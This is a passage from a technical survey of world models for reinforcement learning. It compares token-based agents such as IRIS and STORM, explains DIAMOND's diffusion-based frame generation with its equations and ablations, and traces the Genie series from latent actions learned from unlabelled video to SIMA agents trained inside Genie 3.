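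On Crafter, Δ-IRIS trained ten times as fast as the 64-token IRIS and overtook DreamerV3 after about 3 million frames. On Atari 100k, it trained in 26 hours per game, about a fifth of IRIS's time. The mean human-normalised score rose from IRIS's 1.05 to 1.39, but about 0.29 of that 0.34 gain came from Breakout, where the score rose from 84 to 302. The interquartile mean, which one game cannot dominate, rose from 0.50 to 0.65. Some scores fell, including Demon Attack's, from 2,034 to 533.

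*STORM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had already gone further and put each frame and its action into a single token, so a 20-step segment is only 20 tokens long. Its latent code has the same form as DreamerV2's, which makes STORM close to a Dreamer with a transformer in place of the recurrent network. Its policy also takes the latent state as input, not an image. Training took 4.3 hours per game on a consumer graphics card.

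STORM's mean score was 1.27, or 1.22 without the recorded demonstration that Zhang and colleagues supplied for Freeway. STORM did much better than IRIS in Gopher (8,240 against 2,236) but much worse in Breakout (16 against 84). Zhang and colleagues attribute STORM's trouble with single small moving objects to its autoencoder. The comparison is consistent with the idea that several tokens per frame preserve small objects better than one, although the two agents differ in many other ways.

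STORM also does not generate the parts of a frame in sequence. *Masked Generative Priors Improve World Models Sequence Modelling Capabilities* (2024) replaces STORM's simple predictor with MaskGIT, an image-generation method that fills in hidden tokens over a few rounds, so that tokens chosen in later rounds can depend on those chosen earlier.

### A fixed vocabulary and parallel prediction

Another weakness of IRIS is that the meaning of its tokens can shift, because the autoencoder keeps training while the transformer learns. Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, removed this problem for Craftax-classic, a fast near-copy of Crafter. They cut each image into 81 patches of 7 by 7 pixels and used the patches as the vocabulary. A new patch gets the number of a stored patch if the two are close enough. Otherwise it becomes a new entry,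 and entries never change once stored.

They also replaced token-by-token prediction with block teacher forcing. The transformer computes the probabilities of all 81 tokens in one pass, using only past frames and actions, then samples each token independently.

Dedieu and colleagues added their changes one at a time, measuring reward as a percentage of the maximum after a million steps. An agent modelled on IRIS reached 31.9%. Training the policy on real as well as imagined experience raised this to 43.4%. Encoding each patch separately then raised it to 58.9%, the fixed vocabulary to 65.0% and parallel prediction to 67.4%. Parallel prediction also cut training time from 1,328 to 759 minutes. The final agent was the first to exceed the human experts' average reward of 65.0%, though the experts still unlocked a far wider range of achievements.

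It is unclear how much of this carries over to other environments. The 7-pixel patches match the game's grid, and the reward dropped to 45.6% with 9-pixel patches. Dedieu and colleagues also built a model-free agent that reached 55.5% after 15 minutes of training, more than twice the 25.0% reported for IRIS on Crafter. A slow world model therefore has to perform quite well to be worth using.

Sampling a frame's tokens independently brings back the problem of the opponent who enters from both sides. In Craftax-classic, a creature can move to one neighbouring square, but a model that samples tokens in parallel sometimes shows it on two squares or on none. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*, correct this after the transformer has made its predictions. Their method either copies each new token from the previous frame or generates it, copying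 each old token at most once. A solver picks the assignment that best fits the transformer's probabilities, with a penalty for generating new tokens.

The reward on Craftax-classic rose from 68.6% to 72.5%. A better encoding of each token's position alone raised it to 71.9%, so the copying step added about 0.6 points, roughly the size of the standard errors. The copying step's benefit is clearer on Atari 100k, where Kim and colleagues added it to Simulus and the interquartile mean rose from 0.990 to 1.092.

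*Simulus* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest agent here without such a correction. It feeds the network a set of learned placeholders for the next frame and predicts all the frame's tokens in one further pass. It also extends tokens to lists of numbers and grids of symbols, so the same agent can learn simulated robot control from joint positions. But much of what it adds is unrelated to tokens. Four extra prediction heads estimate the next frame, and the policy earns a bonus in imagination for going where they disagree, which sends it to situations the model does not know well. The world model also trains more often on recordings it predicts badly. The score of 0.990, about twice that of IRIS, is therefore evidence for the combination, and only weak evidence for tokens themselves.

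### When to choose tokens

Tokens suit environments where several distinct things could happen next and the images are made of a limited set of recurring parts, as in most 2D games. IRIS and Δ-IRIS also suit someone who wants a policy that acts on images. The tokeniser, transformer and policy train separately, so one can inspect or replace each of them.

The original IRIS is a poor starting point for a new project. Simulus scores higher than IRIS and needs far fewer passes per frame, but its policy takes tokens as input, so Δ-IRIS is the better choice for an image-based policy. STORM makes sense when training time is short and the task does not depend on one small object.

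IRIS does much better with more data. Its interquartile mean rose from 0.50 with 100,000 steps per game to 2.24 with 10 million, even though Micheli and colleagues trained it far less per real step in the longer run. Larger networks help less reliably when data are scarce. STORM did no better with four or six transformer layers than with two in the games Zhang and colleagues tried, and Kim found that larger single-game world models were less accurate in some Atari games.

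The main risk is losing small details, because the decoder cannot restore what the tokens leave out. IRIS's three developers later helped build DIAMOND, which generates pixels directly instead of using tokens.

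## DIAMOND: predicting the next image by diffusion

DIAMOND's world model is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind most image generators, and it makes each frame of the simulated game from random noise. Diffusion models often need dozens or hundreds of passes through the network to make one image. With its default settings, DIAMOND generates about 190 million simulated frames per game, so much of its design is aimed at producing a usable frame in three passes.

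### Turning noise into a picture

A diffusion model learns to recover pictures from copies that have random noise added to every pixel. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) turned this idea into a strong image generator, known as DDPM. During training, it adds noise to pictures in up to 1,000 small steps, and a network learns to predict the added noise. To generate a new picture, DDPM starts from pure noise and runs the network 1,000 times, removing a little noise each time.

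Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, reduced the method to a noise level and a denoiser. Their version, EDM, is the one DIAMOND uses. Let y be a training picture and n random noise with standard deviation σ. The denoiser D minimises

E ‖D(y + n; σ) − y‖²

at every noise level σ. Pixel values run from −1 to 1 and have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so σ = 0.05 adds a faint grain and σ = 5 buries the picture.

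A denoiser that receives almost pure noise has no picture to recover. Its best guess, in the sense of the smallest squared error, is close to the average of all the training pictures, which is a blur. The sampler therefore moves only part of the way toward the guess and runs the denoiser again at a lower noise level. If the current image x has noise level σ and the next level is σ′, the new image is

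x′ = D(x; σ) + (σ′/σ) · (x − D(x; σ))

The term x − D(x; σ) is the denoiser's estimate of the noise, and the sampler keeps the fraction σ′/σ of it. In the last step σ′ is 0, so the output is the denoiser's final estimate of the clean image. This procedure is Euler's method, and each denoising step runs the network once.

### Adding the past and the action

A denoiser trained only on Breakout frames would generate some plausible Breakout frame. A world model has to generate the frame that follows the current one, so DIAMOND also gives the denoiser the last four frames and actions. The loss becomes

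E ‖D(x̃ₜ₊₁; σ, xₜ₋₃, …, xₜ, aₜ₋₃, …, aₜ) − xₜ₊₁‖²

where x̃ₜ₊₁ is the recorded next frame with noise added.

The network is a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages to capture its layout and then enlarges it, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. The four past frames enter as extra colour channels, so the input has 15 values per pixel instead of three. The actions scale and shift the network's internal signals. A separate, smaller network with its own memory predicts the reward and the end of the episode.

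Four steps cover 16 Atari frames, or about a quarter of a second, compared with 1.3 seconds for IRIS. In an imagined rollout, each generated frame enters this window and the oldest drops out. From the fifth step on, the model's input contains only frames it generated, and any flaw in them becomes part of the next input.

### Why the training target changes with the noise

DIAMOND's denoiser is a mixture of the noisy frame and the output of the neural network F:

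D = c_skip · x̃ + c_out · F(c_in · x̃, …)

with

c_skip = σ_data² / (σ² + σ_data²)

c_out = σ · σ_data / √(σ² + σ_data²)

and σ_data = 0.5, the standard deviation of the pixel values. The factor c_in keeps the network's input at a constant scale, and the dots stand for the past frames, the actions and the noise level. Since D should equal the clean frame x, the network has to output

(x − c_skip · x̃) / c_out

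This target changes with the noise level:

| Noise σ | c_skip | c_out | What F has to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.990 | 0.050 | almost only the noise, with its sign reversed |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.354 | clean frame and noise in equal parts |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.498 | almost only the clean frame |

The mixture keeps the network's task from becoming trivial. At low noise, the input is nearly the clean frame, so a network trained to output that frame could do well by copying its input. F has to predict the noise instead. At high noise, the input is nearly all noise, so copying would work for a network trained to output the noise. F then has to predict the frame, using only the past frames and the action.

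DDPM's network predicts the noise at every level. In Karras and colleagues' notation, c_skip = 1 and c_out = −σ, so any error in the network's output is multiplied by σ in the image. At σ = 5, an output error of 0.1 shifts a pixel by 0.5, a quarter of the range from black to white. With EDM's mixture, c_out never exceeds 0.5, so the same error shifts the pixel by 0.05.

DIAMOND trains mostly on medium noise levels, because the target is hard to learn from when the noise is very low or very high. It draws the natural logarithm of the noise level σ from a normal distribution with mean −0.4 and standard deviation 1.2, so about two thirds of the noise levels lie between 0.2 and 2.2.

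### A thousand steps of Breakout

Alonso and colleagues compared DDPM and EDM in Breakout. They trained one model of each kind, with the same network architecture, on the same 100,000 frames recorded from an expert policy. They then generated 1,000 time steps with each model, a little over a minute of play, using at most ten denoising steps per frame.

The DDPM model soon generated images unlike real Breakout screens. The fewer denoising steps it used, the faster its errors accumulated. The EDM model stayed stable over the whole rollout, even with a single denoising step.

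Alonso and colleagues measured this on 400 recorded runs of 1,000 steps that neither model had trained on. They started each model from the first frame of a run, gave it the recorded actions, and tracked how far its pixels drifted from the recording. DDPM improved with more denoising steps, but with ten it was still less stable than EDM with one. EDM's remaining drift came from the generated game taking a different course from the recorded one, whereas DDPM's frames also shifted in colour.

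Alonso et al. attribute DDPM's failure to the start of sampling, when the input is nearly pure noise. A network trained to predict noise learns to return such an input almost unchanged, which gives a poor estimate of the frame that a few more sampling steps cannot correct.

The test is convincing evidence of stability but weaker evidence of accuracy. A ball in the wrong place barely changes the average pixel drift because it covers so few pixels. The actions also came from the same kind of expert play as the training data, which is easier to simulate than the play of a policy that is still learning. However, DIAMOND's policy trains on rollouts of only 15 steps, so the 1,000-step test is far longer than it needs.

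### An opponent who could go either way

One denoising step is enough when the next frame is certain, as it nearly always is in Breakout. In Boxing, the policy controls the white boxer and the game controls the black one. With one step, DIAMOND drew the white boxer sharply, because the model receives the policy's action as input, but it blurred the black boxer across his possible positions. With three steps, it drew both boxers sharply.

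A single pixel shows why. Suppose it will be bright (+0.5) if the boxer moves left and dark (−0.5) if he moves right, with equal probability. For this case the best possible denoiser has an exact formula:

D(x; σ) = 0.5 · tanh(0.5x / σ²)

Suppose the noise level starts at σ = 5 and the random starting value is x = 4. The denoiser returns 0.04, which is almost exactly mid-grey, and a one-step sampler would stop there. A three-step sampler, with noise levels of 5, 1 and 0.2 for example, keeps a fifth of the estimated noise and moves to x = 0.83. The denoiser now returns 0.20, because the leftover noise makes "bright" more likely. After the next step x is 0.32 and the denoiser returns 0.50, so the pixel is fully bright. A starting value of −4 would have produced a dark pixel.

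The random start thus determines which of the possible futures is generated, and the later steps keep to it. The network processes the whole frame at once, so all the pixels can be consistent with the same position. IRIS achieves this consistency by generating its tokens in sequence.

Alonso and colleagues chose three denoising steps for every game. To check this choice, they trained agents with one step on the ten games where DIAMOND had done best. The mean human-normalised score fell from 3.05 to 1.96. Scores fell from 86.9 to 41.9 in Boxing, from 20,673 to 5,084 in Road Runner, and from 132.5 to 50.8 in Breakout, although the one-step model had looked stable there. In Asterix, however, the one-step agent scored much higher, 6,687 against 3,699, and it scored slightly higher in Krull and Pong.

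This is modest evidence for three steps. Each one-step result comes from a single training run, while each three-step result is an average of five. The games were also chosen because the three-step agent had done best on them, which biases the comparison in its favour.

### Flickering enemies

Alonso and colleagues also compared the frames that DIAMOND and IRIS imagine, after training both world models on the same 100,000 expert frames per game. In Asterix, where the player must collect rewards and avoid enemies, IRIS showed an enemy that turned into a reward in the next frame, back into an enemy in the one after, and then into a reward again. In IRIS's Breakout frames, the bricks and score changed for no reason, and in its Road Runner frames, the small blue dots that earn points appeared and disappeared. DIAMOND's frames had none of these faults. In Breakout, DIAMOND also raised the displayed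 score by 7 when the ball broke a red brick, as the real game does.

These errors cover only a few pixels, but a policy trained on frames where enemies briefly appear as rewards gets contradictory signals about what to pursue. DIAMOND also produces its better frames without more computation than IRIS, since it runs a smaller network three times per frame, while IRIS needs 16 passes.

The examples are hand-picked, but an early experiment that measured image quality supports the same conclusion. Alonso and colleagues trained versions of the models with 111 to 181 million parameters on 2.6 hours of the shooting game Counter-Strike and 3.6 hours of motorway driving. They gave each model six frames from real clips, along with the recorded actions, and had it generate the frames that followed. They scored the results by Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of real and generated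 video and is lower when the two are more alike.

| Model | FVD, Counter-Strike | FVD, driving | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 509.1 | 733.7 | 266.7 |
| IRIS, 16 tokens | 110.1 | 368.7 | 4.2 |
| IRIS, 64 tokens | 85.7 | 276.9 | 1.5 |
| DIAMOND, 20 denoising steps | 34.8 | 80.3 | 7.4 |

DIAMOND generated the best video by a wide margin and was faster than IRIS even with 20 denoising steps. DreamerV3 was far faster than both, and its poor video matters less because its policy never receives the decoded frames.

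### Did better frames cause better play?

DIAMOND scored higher than IRIS in all three games with flickering details: 3,699 against 854 in Asterix, 132.5 against 83.7 in Breakout, and 20,673 against 9,615 in Road Runner. Since the two agents learn in similar ways, Alonso and colleagues conclude that the improvement likely comes from the world model.

That is plausible for these games, but they are only some of the 26 tested. Over all of them, DIAMOND scored higher than IRIS in 18 and lower in eight, including Demon Attack (288 against 2,034) and Battle Zone (4,702 against 13,074). The agents also differ in more than their images. DIAMOND's rollouts last 15 steps and IRIS's last 20. In the real game, DIAMOND's policy receives the original frames, while IRIS's receives frames that its autoencoder has compressed and restored. The world models in the visual comparison also learned from expert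 recordings, so they are not the ones in which the two agents trained.

Experiments that change only the world model's frames are better evidence. Lu and colleagues ran one in Pong, training the world models of DIAMOND and four other agents on the same 100,000 recorded steps, with and without an extra loss term for the ball. The term is the average squared error over the ball's pixels alone, so the ball matters to the loss despite its small size. They then trained the same kind of image-based policy from scratch in each frozen model. With the extra term, the average real-game score of policies trained in DIAMOND's model rose from −9.6 to −1.0. For three of the other four models, the score rose by between 5.8 and 12.0 points.

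This is fairly strong evidence that drawing a decisive object correctly helps the policy. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because Lu and colleagues chose the weight of the extra term using the same game scores they report. The improved scores are also still far below a perfect 21. The fifth model, STORM's, did not improve at all. Its main fault was that the game responded poorly to the player's actions, which a better-drawn ball cannot fix.

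Evidence from robotics is mixed on whether better video prediction produces better policies. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) compares three versions of a video model used to improve a robot policy. On one group of tasks, the version with the worst video quality raised the policy's success rate by 0.8%, while the two better ones raised it by 13.8% and 33.4%. *DRILL* (2026) argues that an excellent next-frame predictor can still give a policy weak learning signals, so its method adjusts the world model based on how well the policy performs after training in it.

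The clearest challenge comes from *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026). It builds on DIAMOND's code but applies diffusion to a learned representation one-twelfth the size of the frame, and has no decoder to restore the image, so it generates no frames. Its mean score on Atari 100k was 1.450, almost the same as DIAMOND's 1.459, and each run took 38 hours on a data-centre graphics card instead of 98. JEDI's score is slightly inflated because Lim and colleagues report the better of two settings for each game.

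JEDI and DIAMOND do well in different games. JEDI's largest relative gains over DIAMOND include Bank Heist, Demon Attack and Hero, where DIAMOND had also lost to IRIS. In Demon Attack, DIAMOND's policy stayed in a corner and fired to little effect, while JEDI's followed the enemies. Lim and colleagues suggest that a compact input helps most in complex games with many possible actions, because DIAMOND's policy has to learn to interpret raw images as well as to play. They have not tested this explanation directly.

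Accurate small details probably explain part of DIAMOND's advantage in games like Breakout and Road Runner, but not its average score, which an agent without images can match.

### Counter-Strike on one graphics card

Atari screens are simple, so Alonso and colleagues also trained DIAMOND's world model on Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, a 3D first-person shooter. They used 87 hours of recorded online play (5 million frames at 16 frames per second) on a single map, Dust II. People played in this model with a keyboard and mouse, but the researchers trained no policy in it.

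Generating full frames of 280 by 150 pixels would have taken too much compute, so the world model works at 56 by 30 pixels and a smaller diffusion model enlarges the result. The world model still takes three denoising steps, and the enlarging model ten. Together they have 381 million parameters, compared with 4 million for the Atari version. Training took 12 days on one consumer graphics card. The model runs at ten frames per second, somewhat slower than the recorded game.

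It stays coherent for hundreds of steps, but its mistakes show what it has failed to learn:

- **Forgotten rooms.** When a player walks up to a wall or loses sight of the surroundings, the recent frames no longer show where the player is. The model may then generate a different part of the map or a new weapon.
- **Repeated jumps.** In the real game, pressing "jump" in mid-air has no effect. People rarely do this, so the recordings contain few examples, and the model lets the player jump again and again.
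- **Rarely visited places.** The model drifts away from realistic frames more often in parts of the map where the recordings contain little play.

When the user pressed "slow down" in the earlier driving model, the model also stopped the traffic ahead, so the car in front came closer. In the recordings, drivers mostly brake when the traffic brakes, and the model learned that the two go together but not which causes which. A policy trained in such a model could learn the wrong lesson about braking.

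Alonso and colleagues expect more data and a larger network to fix many of these problems, but not the short memory. They first tried to improve how the model handles past frames by encoding them with a separate network, but this gave worse video than stacking the frames. *EDELINE* instead adds a state space model, a recurrent network that condenses the whole history with computation proportional to its length. It reports better results than earlier agents on visually demanding Atari games, on Crafter, which requires memory, and in the 3D game VizDoom.

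### Denoising several frames at once

Generating frames one after another is slow because each frame must be finished before the policy can choose an action, and the next frame cannot start until the policy has chosen. On a consumer graphics card, DIAMOND takes 20.4 milliseconds to imagine one step for a batch of 32 rollouts, including 12.7 milliseconds for the three denoising steps.

*Horizon Imagination* (Cohen, Nabati and colleagues, 2026) denoises several future frames in parallel, with nearer frames always further along than later ones. For a 32-frame rollout, the sequential version runs the denoiser 32 times, once per frame, while the fastest parallel version runs it only 16 times. Each parallel run works on about six neighbouring frames, and each frame still gets two or three rounds of denoising.

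Later frames depend on actions the policy has not yet chosen, so the policy chooses actions from frames that are still noisy and revises them before every denoising step. If it drew a new random action each time, the actions would keep changing even when the policy's action probabilities did not, and the frames that depend on them would become incoherent.

Cohen and colleagues solve this by fixing the random numbers at the start. Suppose there are two actions, "jump" and "wait", and the random number for this step is 0.6. The policy jumps only if its probability of jumping is above 0.6, so the action stays "wait" when that probability moves from 0.50 to 0.55 as the frame clears. In a simulation with ten actions and 16 denoising steps, this method changed the action at most once on average, while drawing new random numbers at each denoising step changed it at more than half of the steps. With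 new draws, the agent's scores dropped substantially, and in Boxing and Gopher they collapsed.

Halving the number of denoising runs cut training time from about 27 hours per Atari game to about 19 on a data-centre graphics card. Training time fell by less than half because the autoencoder and the world model take as long to train as before. Scores held up in all eight environments tested, which were four Atari games and four tasks in Craftium, a 3D world similar to Minecraft.

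The experiments also complicate the use of video quality as a measure. With more denoising runs, the generated video was more realistic by FVD, but in some cases its pixels differed more from the recording. Some of this is expected, because a blurred boxer halfway between two positions has a smaller squared error, on average, than a sharp boxer in the wrong position.

Horizon Imagination differs from DIAMOND in more than speed. It denoises compressed codes from an autoencoder, and its policy acts on those codes, so it gives up the image-based policy that makes DIAMOND's model a direct substitute for the game. It also works only with a fixed list of actions. Cohen and colleagues compared it with their own sequential version, and Lim and colleagues report that it does not yet match DIAMOND's scores. Dreamer 4 also reduces the computation needed for denoising, but does so by training the denoiser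 to take larger steps.

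## Genie: playable worlds learned from video without action labels

Dreamer, IRIS and DIAMOND learn from recordings that include the player's actions. Most video has no such record. Uploaded gameplay, for example, usually shows the screen but not the button presses. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained Genie, a world model, on video without action labels. From a single image, such as a photograph or a hand-drawn sketch, Genie generates a 2D platform game that a person can play frame by frame. Google DeepMind has since announced three successors that produce far better worlds, but it has published far less about how they work.

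### From video to a playable game

Genie combines a video tokeniser, a latent action model and a dynamics model. The tokeniser turns frames into codes from a vocabulary of 1,024, using the same kind of table lookup as IRIS. It keeps much more detail because it uses about 920 tokens for a 160 by 90 pixel frame, while IRIS uses 16 for its smaller frames. Unlike IRIS's tokens, Genie's also contain information from earlier frames in the clip. Including this information lowered FVD from 114.5 to 81.4 in a comparison of tokenisers of similar size.

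At this level of detail, a 16-frame clip contains about 14,700 tokens, and an ordinary transformer would have to relate some 217 million pairs of them. Genie's transformers alternate between layers that relate tokens within one frame and layers that relate tokens at the same position across frames. Together, these layers relate about 14 million pairs, and the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of frames instead of its square.

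The latent action model supplies the missing controls. Its encoder E receives all the frames up to the present and also the next one. It outputs a vector, and the model replaces this with the closest of eight learned vectors, which is the latent action ãₜ. A decoder D then has to restore the next frame from the earlier frames and the latent actions:

ãₜ = nearest of 8 codes to E(x₁, …, xₜ, xₜ₊₁)

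x̂ₜ₊₁ = D(x₁, …, xₜ, ã₁, …, ãₜ)

Training reduces the difference between x̂ₜ₊₁ and the real frame xₜ₊₁.

The dynamics model generates the frames the player sees. It predicts the next frame's tokens from the past frames' tokens and the latent actions, using MaskGIT to fill in the new tokens over 25 rounds. It trains at the same time as the latent action model, but its errors do not change the latent action codes.

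During play, the next frame does not exist yet, so Genie cannot infer an action from it. Genie therefore drops the encoder and decoder of the latent action model and keeps only the eight vectors. The player supplies a starting image and picks a number from 0 to 7, the dynamics model generates the next frame, and the player picks again. Nobody knows in advance what each number does, but Bruce and colleagues found that the effects stay the same from one image to another, so a player can learn the controls by trying them.

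### Why eight codes come to mean actions

The data contains no action labels, and the loss depends only on how well the decoder reconstructs the next frame. The codes therefore come to represent whatever the decoder needs to predict that frame but can't get from its other inputs.

The decoder already has the earlier frames, and from them it can predict most of the next one, including the scenery, the arc of a falling character and the path of an enemy that walks back and forth. A code therefore lowers the loss only if it adds information that the decoder can't predict from those frames. In a platform game, that is mainly which button the player presses.

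With a vocabulary of only eight, each code carries at most three bits. An uncompressed frame takes up 345,600, so a code cannot describe the next frame in any detail. It can, however, indicate how the character moves. If the character is equally likely to stand still, walk left, walk right or jump, the decoder's best prediction without a code is a faint blend of all four outcomes, and two bits are enough to identify the right one. Few other uses of two bits would improve the picture as much, because the whole background often scrolls when the character moves.

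All the videos also share the same eight codes, so each code has to describe a change that recurs in many games, such as everything shifting left, rather than the appearance of one particular coin. Bruce and colleagues found some benefit from using more codes, but this made the game harder to play for both people and AI agents.

This pressure does not guarantee that the codes will represent the player's actions. A code captures whichever unpredictable change affects the picture most, which could be camera shake or a second player's movement, so the choice of videos matters. Bruce and colleagues removed clips with menu screens and streamers' faces to improve the quality of the data, and this probably also made the codes match the player's actions more closely.

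### The data and the measure of control

Genie's training data began as public internet videos whose titles suggested 2D platform games, cut into 55 million 16-second clips, or about 244,000 hours. Team members rated 10,000 videos by hand in about ten hours. A small classifier trained on the best and worst of these then selected 6.8 million clips, or 30,000 hours. A model with 580 million parameters generated better video after training on this smaller set (FVD 54.8) than on the full one (61.4).

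Genie's final dynamics model has 10.1 billion parameters, and the tokeniser and latent action model bring the total to 10.7 billion. DIAMOND's Atari model has 4 million. Training Genie's dynamics model took 256 of Google's TPU chips.

To measure whether the codes control anything, Bruce and colleagues compare two generated versions of a recorded clip. One uses the latent actions that the encoder inferred from the clip, and the other uses latent actions picked at random. The measure is

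ΔₜPSNR = PSNR(xₜ, x̂ₜ) − PSNR(xₜ, x̂′ₜ)

where xₜ is the recorded frame, x̂ₜ the frame generated with the inferred actions and x̂′ₜ the one generated with random actions. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures in decibels how closely two images match. If random codes worked as well as inferred ones, the difference would be 0. Bruce and colleagues measure it at the fourth frame.

A version of Genie with 2.5 billion parameters scored 1.91 decibels on platform games, which means that random actions led to roughly 1.55 times the squared pixel error of the inferred ones. A version whose latent action model received tokens instead of pixels scored only 1.33, even though its video was slightly better by FVD (38.8 against 40.1). Bruce and colleagues suspect that tokenisation discards some information about movement.

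The measure shows that the codes affect the picture, but not that they correspond to actions such as "left" or "jump". The encoder infers each code from the frame that the model then tries to reproduce, so a code that passed on some detail of the scenery would also raise the score. The generated frames are better evidence that the codes represent actions. Repeating one code five times from four different starting frames had the same effect on the character each time, and the codes included left, right, jump and no movement.

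The method also works outside games. Bruce and colleagues trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model on videos of robot arms, without using the recorded controls. It learned codes that consistently moved the arm up, down or left, and it generated video of a bag of crisps deforming when the arm gripped it.

### Imitating experts from unlabelled video

Bruce and colleagues ran their agent experiment in CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. They had videos of an expert agent playing, but withheld the recorded actions. Instead, they used the frozen latent action model, which had trained on internet videos and had almost certainly never encountered CoinRun, to assign a latent action to each pair of consecutive frames. They then trained a policy to predict the expert's latent action in each situation.

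Such a policy outputs latent action codes from 0 to 7, which CoinRun does not accept. To translate them, Bruce and colleagues ran the latent action model on a small set of expert samples that included the real actions, and listed the real actions that occurred with each code. When the policy outputs code 3, for example, the program picks a real action from that code's list.

With 200 labelled samples, the policy solved as many levels as one trained on the expert's real actions throughout. So few are enough because the table has eight rows, an average of 25 samples per row. The translation also does not depend on what is on the screen, so the skill has to come from the policy. This is good evidence that the latent actions correspond to real controls in an unfamiliar game.

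The experiment used neither the dynamics model nor a reward, so it provides no evidence about training a policy inside Genie. The policy learned by copying videos of an expert player instead of by trial and error. It needed those videos, and nothing in the method would make it better than that player.

Latent actions also work less well than real ones when both are available. *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) re-implements Genie and trains two versions on recordings of random CoinRun play. The versions differ only in that one infers latent actions and the other receives the real ones. The latent version learned to reproduce all seven of the game's actions, but the version with real actions had better image quality and control because it avoided inference errors. Latent actions are therefore most useful for the vast amount of video that has no action labels.

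The first Genie had two serious weaknesses as a simulator. It could use only 16 frames of context, or 1.6 seconds of video at ten frames per second, so scenery changed once it had been off screen for a while. It also generated only about one frame per second. DeepMind released neither the model nor its data, but the paper explains how to train a small CoinRun version on one chip in under a week.

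### Genie 2, 3 and 4

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) moved from flat platform games to 3D worlds. The model starts from an image and responds to a keyboard and mouse. An autoencoder compresses the frames, and a large transformer generates new compressed frames one at a time by diffusion. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of the player's actions by comparing the model's predictions with and without the action and exaggerating the difference.

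Genie 2 could reproduce parts of a scene that had been out of view. Its worlds lasted up to a minute, though most of the published examples run for 10 to 20 seconds. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, the worlds often broke down well before the one-minute limit. In one outtake from the Genie 2 announcement, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing. The published examples come from a slow, full-quality model, and a faster version ran in real time with poorer images.

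Genie 3, announced in August 2025, runs in real time at 24 frames per second and raises the resolution from 360p to 720p. Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and that its visual memory reaches back about one minute. That is about 1,440 frames, compared with 16 for the first Genie and four for DIAMOND. Genie 3 must generate each frame within about 42 milliseconds, using the description, the actions and the earlier frames, so its consistency does not come from a stored 3D map. Users can also type events during play, such as a change in the weather or a new character, and the model updates the scene to include them.

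Genie 4, which followed in October 2026, relies more on other Google models. Gemini Omni, a video-generation model, helps keep its worlds realistic. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, describes how a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, splits complicated requests into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and revises the steps if the user asks for something else.

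Published figures for how long a world lasts are hard to reconcile. Gangwar reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit, although DeepMind had announced a few minutes for Genie 3. Hadsell and colleagues list a session length of only about a minute among Genie 4's limitations. One to two minutes is a reasonable working figure.

| | Genie (2024) | Genie 2 (2024) | Genie 3 (2025) | Genie 4 (2026) |
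|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 2D platform games | 3D | 3D | 3D with sound |
| Controls | 8 learned codes | keyboard and mouse | navigation keys, typed events | keyboard, mouse, typed events |
| Speed | about 1 frame per second | real time at reduced quality | 24 frames per second | real time |
| Duration | 16-frame memory | up to 1 minute, mostly 10–20 seconds | a few minutes | 1 to 2 minutes |
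| Published design | full, with parameter counts | outline | frame-by-frame generation | role of the Gemini models |
| Published training data | 30,000 hours of platform-game video | "a large video dataset" | none | none |

Only the first Genie is documented as having learned its controls from unlabelled video. Genie 2 and its successors respond to ordinary keys, but DeepMind has not explained whether the actions in their training data came from recorded key presses, latent actions or a mixture. Because of these gaps in the last two rows, the later models are not evidence that latent actions work at a larger scale, although they may well use them.

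Google has expanded access to its recent Genie models more than it has expanded their documentation. *Project Genie*, its prototype app for creating and exploring worlds, initially let adult subscribers to its most expensive AI plan in the United States use Genie 3. Genie 4 went to selected testers at launch and is now available in the same app and through Google's developer APIs.

### Agents inside the generated worlds

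DeepMind has tested agents from its SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) series in these worlds. A SIMA agent receives the screen image and an instruction in ordinary language, and it responds with keyboard and mouse actions, so it can act in a Genie world without modification.

In a Genie 2 forest scene with two houses, a SIMA agent followed instructions to open the blue door or the red one. Parker-Holder and colleagues also had it walk behind a house to check whether Genie 2 generated a sensible view from there. In Genie 3, the agent pursued several goals in each world. Genie 3 received only the agent's navigation actions, not its goal, so it could not steer events toward success. The agent was trained elsewhere, and these demonstrations show that the worlds are stable enough for an agent to act in.

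The current agent, SIMA 2, is a version of Google's Gemini Flash-Lite model that learned mainly from recordings of people playing commercial 3D games. The SIMA Team (2025, *SIMA 2*) then improved it with reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check, using only games and research environments. The resulting agent could navigate to landmarks in photorealistic Genie 3 worlds, which looked quite unlike its training games.

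### Learning inside Genie 3

The SIMA Team also trained SIMA 2 on its own attempts inside Genie 3, which is the closest published case to reinforcement learning in a Genie world. They divided a set of generated worlds into urban scenes for training and natural scenes for testing. Most tasks involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop. SIMA 2 attempted the urban tasks, a separate Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 then trained on the scored attempts.

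Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, on a scale where 50 counts as success. The agent also did better on most of the tasks in natural scenes, where it had not trained, so it had learned something more general than the layout of particular streets.

The agent improved through scored trial and error, but it is unclear whether this counts as reinforcement learning in the strict sense, because the SIMA Team does not explain how the scores were used in training. The description fits both imitating only the best attempts and using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The SIMA Team calls the result a "preliminary working example".

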